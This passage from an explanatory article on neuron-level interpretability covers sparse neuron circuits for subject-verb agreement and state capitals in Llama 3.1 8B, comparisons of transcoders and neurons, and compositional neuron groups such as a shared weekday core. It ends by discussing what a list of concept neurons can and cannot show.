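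A finished model has fixed weights, so drift doesn't make a list of its neurons wrong. The list may not hold after further training or for the next version of the model.

### Sparse circuits of neurons

Neurons also have advantages over learned features. When introducing the calibrated profile, Wilam pointed out that reading neurons directly requires no second trained network and identifies units that anyone can remove from the model. An autoencoder only approximates the model's vectors, and the part it misses has no interpretation but can still affect the output.

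Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are, because many used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates.

To measure how good a circuit is, they give the model a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars" and take the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. They then replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with average values:

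faithfulness = (difference with only the circuit intact − difference with nothing intact) / (normal difference − difference with nothing intact)

If the normal difference is 4.0, the difference with nothing intact is 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also do the reverse, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else. If the difference then falls to 0.2, the same formula gives 0.05, which they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. They measure completeness because a circuit could reproduce the behaviour even when other neurons could do so equally well without it.

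For each of four sentence types, units were selected using 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 other pairs. The comparison used public autoencoders with eight times as many features as the model's vectors have coordinates, and the autoencoder's error could also count as a unit. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons needed somewhat more units than circuits of features. With the simplified backward pass, this difference disappeared, and the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier was nearly perfect on both completeness and faithfulness.

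This is strong evidence that, for agreement, neurons can be as compact a unit as features. But the neurons in a sparse circuit can still be polysemantic, because a behaviour that needs only a few neurons may share them with other behaviours. A neuron could be essential for agreement and also help with cooking recipes, and the agreement test would not reveal the second role.

The same study also looked at how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its method found a circuit of 257 important neurons. The researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by role into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

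Some neurons matched their group only loosely. One of the two in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promoted words ending in "un". Neuron 8079 in layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group, had a clearer role. Changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. So one neuron can control an identifiable step in a model's reasoning, at least in questions with a fixed form.

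*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives further evidence that features and neurons are less different than they seem. It studies transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a feed-forward layer computes. Many of their features tracked a single neuron in what they detect, what they write and when they are active. The remaining features varied between training runs, but many of them represented interpretable concepts that no single neuron did. A single neuron may therefore be the right unit for some concepts and too small for others.

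### Groups of neurons that are active together

A concept can also belong to a small group of neurons without belonging to any one of them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups by factorising a table of activations, with one row for each neuron in a layer and one column for each token of a text:

A ≈ Z Y

Each column of Z is a group, with a weight for every neuron, and Y gives how strongly each group is present on each token. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so the method can only add groups together to produce a token's activations. It keeps the groups small by setting all but the largest weights in each column of Z to zero. The direction that a group writes to the residual stream is the sum of the neurons' output weights, each multiplied by that neuron's weight in the group.

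Like an autoencoder, this method needs no labels. But its features are groups of the model's own neurons, so a researcher can see which neurons are in each feature and which tokens led the method to group them.

Shafran and colleagues compared 100 groups of neurons per layer with autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each group or feature, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the fitting sentences, which was about as good as the result for the public autoencoders. The test is fairly easy, since even a tiny difference counts as a success.

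The steering results favoured the groups more clearly. The researchers added each direction while the model continued the words "I think that", trying seven strengths and both signs. A language model then rated the text for fluency and how well it expressed the concept. The groups beat the autoencoders in every layer tested and often matched or beat mean-difference vectors, which use labelled sentences.

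The comparison with the public autoencoders may not be entirely fair, because their 100 features were a random sample from much larger sets. A small number of groups probably captures broader concepts, which may be easier to express in a short text. But the groups also did better than autoencoders with the same data and number of features, so this can't explain the whole advantage. These experiments used fewer than 500 groups, so it is unknown whether the method works with thousands.

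#### A shared core for the days of the week

The groups for the seven weekdays shared many neurons. To find out what the shared neurons do, Shafran and colleagues amplified them in GPT-2 large, and separately amplified the neurons that belonged to only one day. The table shows how the logits of four of the days changed.

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
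| Shared by all days | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Monday only | 2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | 4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

The shared neurons promote all the days, while the others mostly promote one day and suppress the rest. The table has no unrelated words, so the rise of about five logits in the first row could partly reflect an increase for all words. Such an increase can't explain the differences between days in the other rows, which show that a specific concept can arise from a general group of neurons plus a few specialised ones. Hate speech might work similarly, with shared neurons for hostility and others for particular targets.

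### What a list of ten concept neurons can mean

If a concept is a direction, a useful list needs to say how much of that direction its neurons cover. Let z be the direction in activation space, scaled to length 1. Zeroing a set of neurons removes the share

s = Σ z_k²

of the signal along z, where the sum runs over the neurons in the set. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 covers 0.87², or about 75%, of the hate direction, which is why zeroing it lowers the score to 0.25. A direction spread evenly over 1,000 neurons would lose only 1% if someone zeroed ten of them.

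Wilam's profiles give a rough idea of how widely a concept might spread in a real model. Almost all the constructs had at least half of their profile's squared length in 7,373 neurons. If exactly half were spread evenly over them, any ten would cover 0.07% of the total. The real entries are uneven, so the top ten must cover more, but the estimate shows how much a short list can leave out. If hate is similarly spread out, zeroing ten neurons should make slurs only slightly less likely. The enormous drop in NEAT's hate experiment would then be another sign of general damage.

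The experiments with activation ranges suggest that a list of concept neurons should also give the range in which each neuron represents the concept. An edit could then change the neuron only within that range. Because of the results on relearning and drift, the list should identify the exact version of the model, and anyone who trains the model further should repeat the search. Those results also mean that deleting the listed neurons may not remove a concept permanently.

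The evidence for sparse neuron circuits gives more support to lists of neurons, but no reason to stop at ten. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for grammatical agreement, which is probably simpler than hate. It would be better to add neurons until faithfulness stops improving on new examples.

Neuron groups raise a different problem, because a ranking doesn't show which neurons work together. The ten highest-ranked neurons for "Monday" could all belong to the core that the seven days share. They would pass an ablation test on sentences about Monday, but boosting them would promote "Thursday" just as much.
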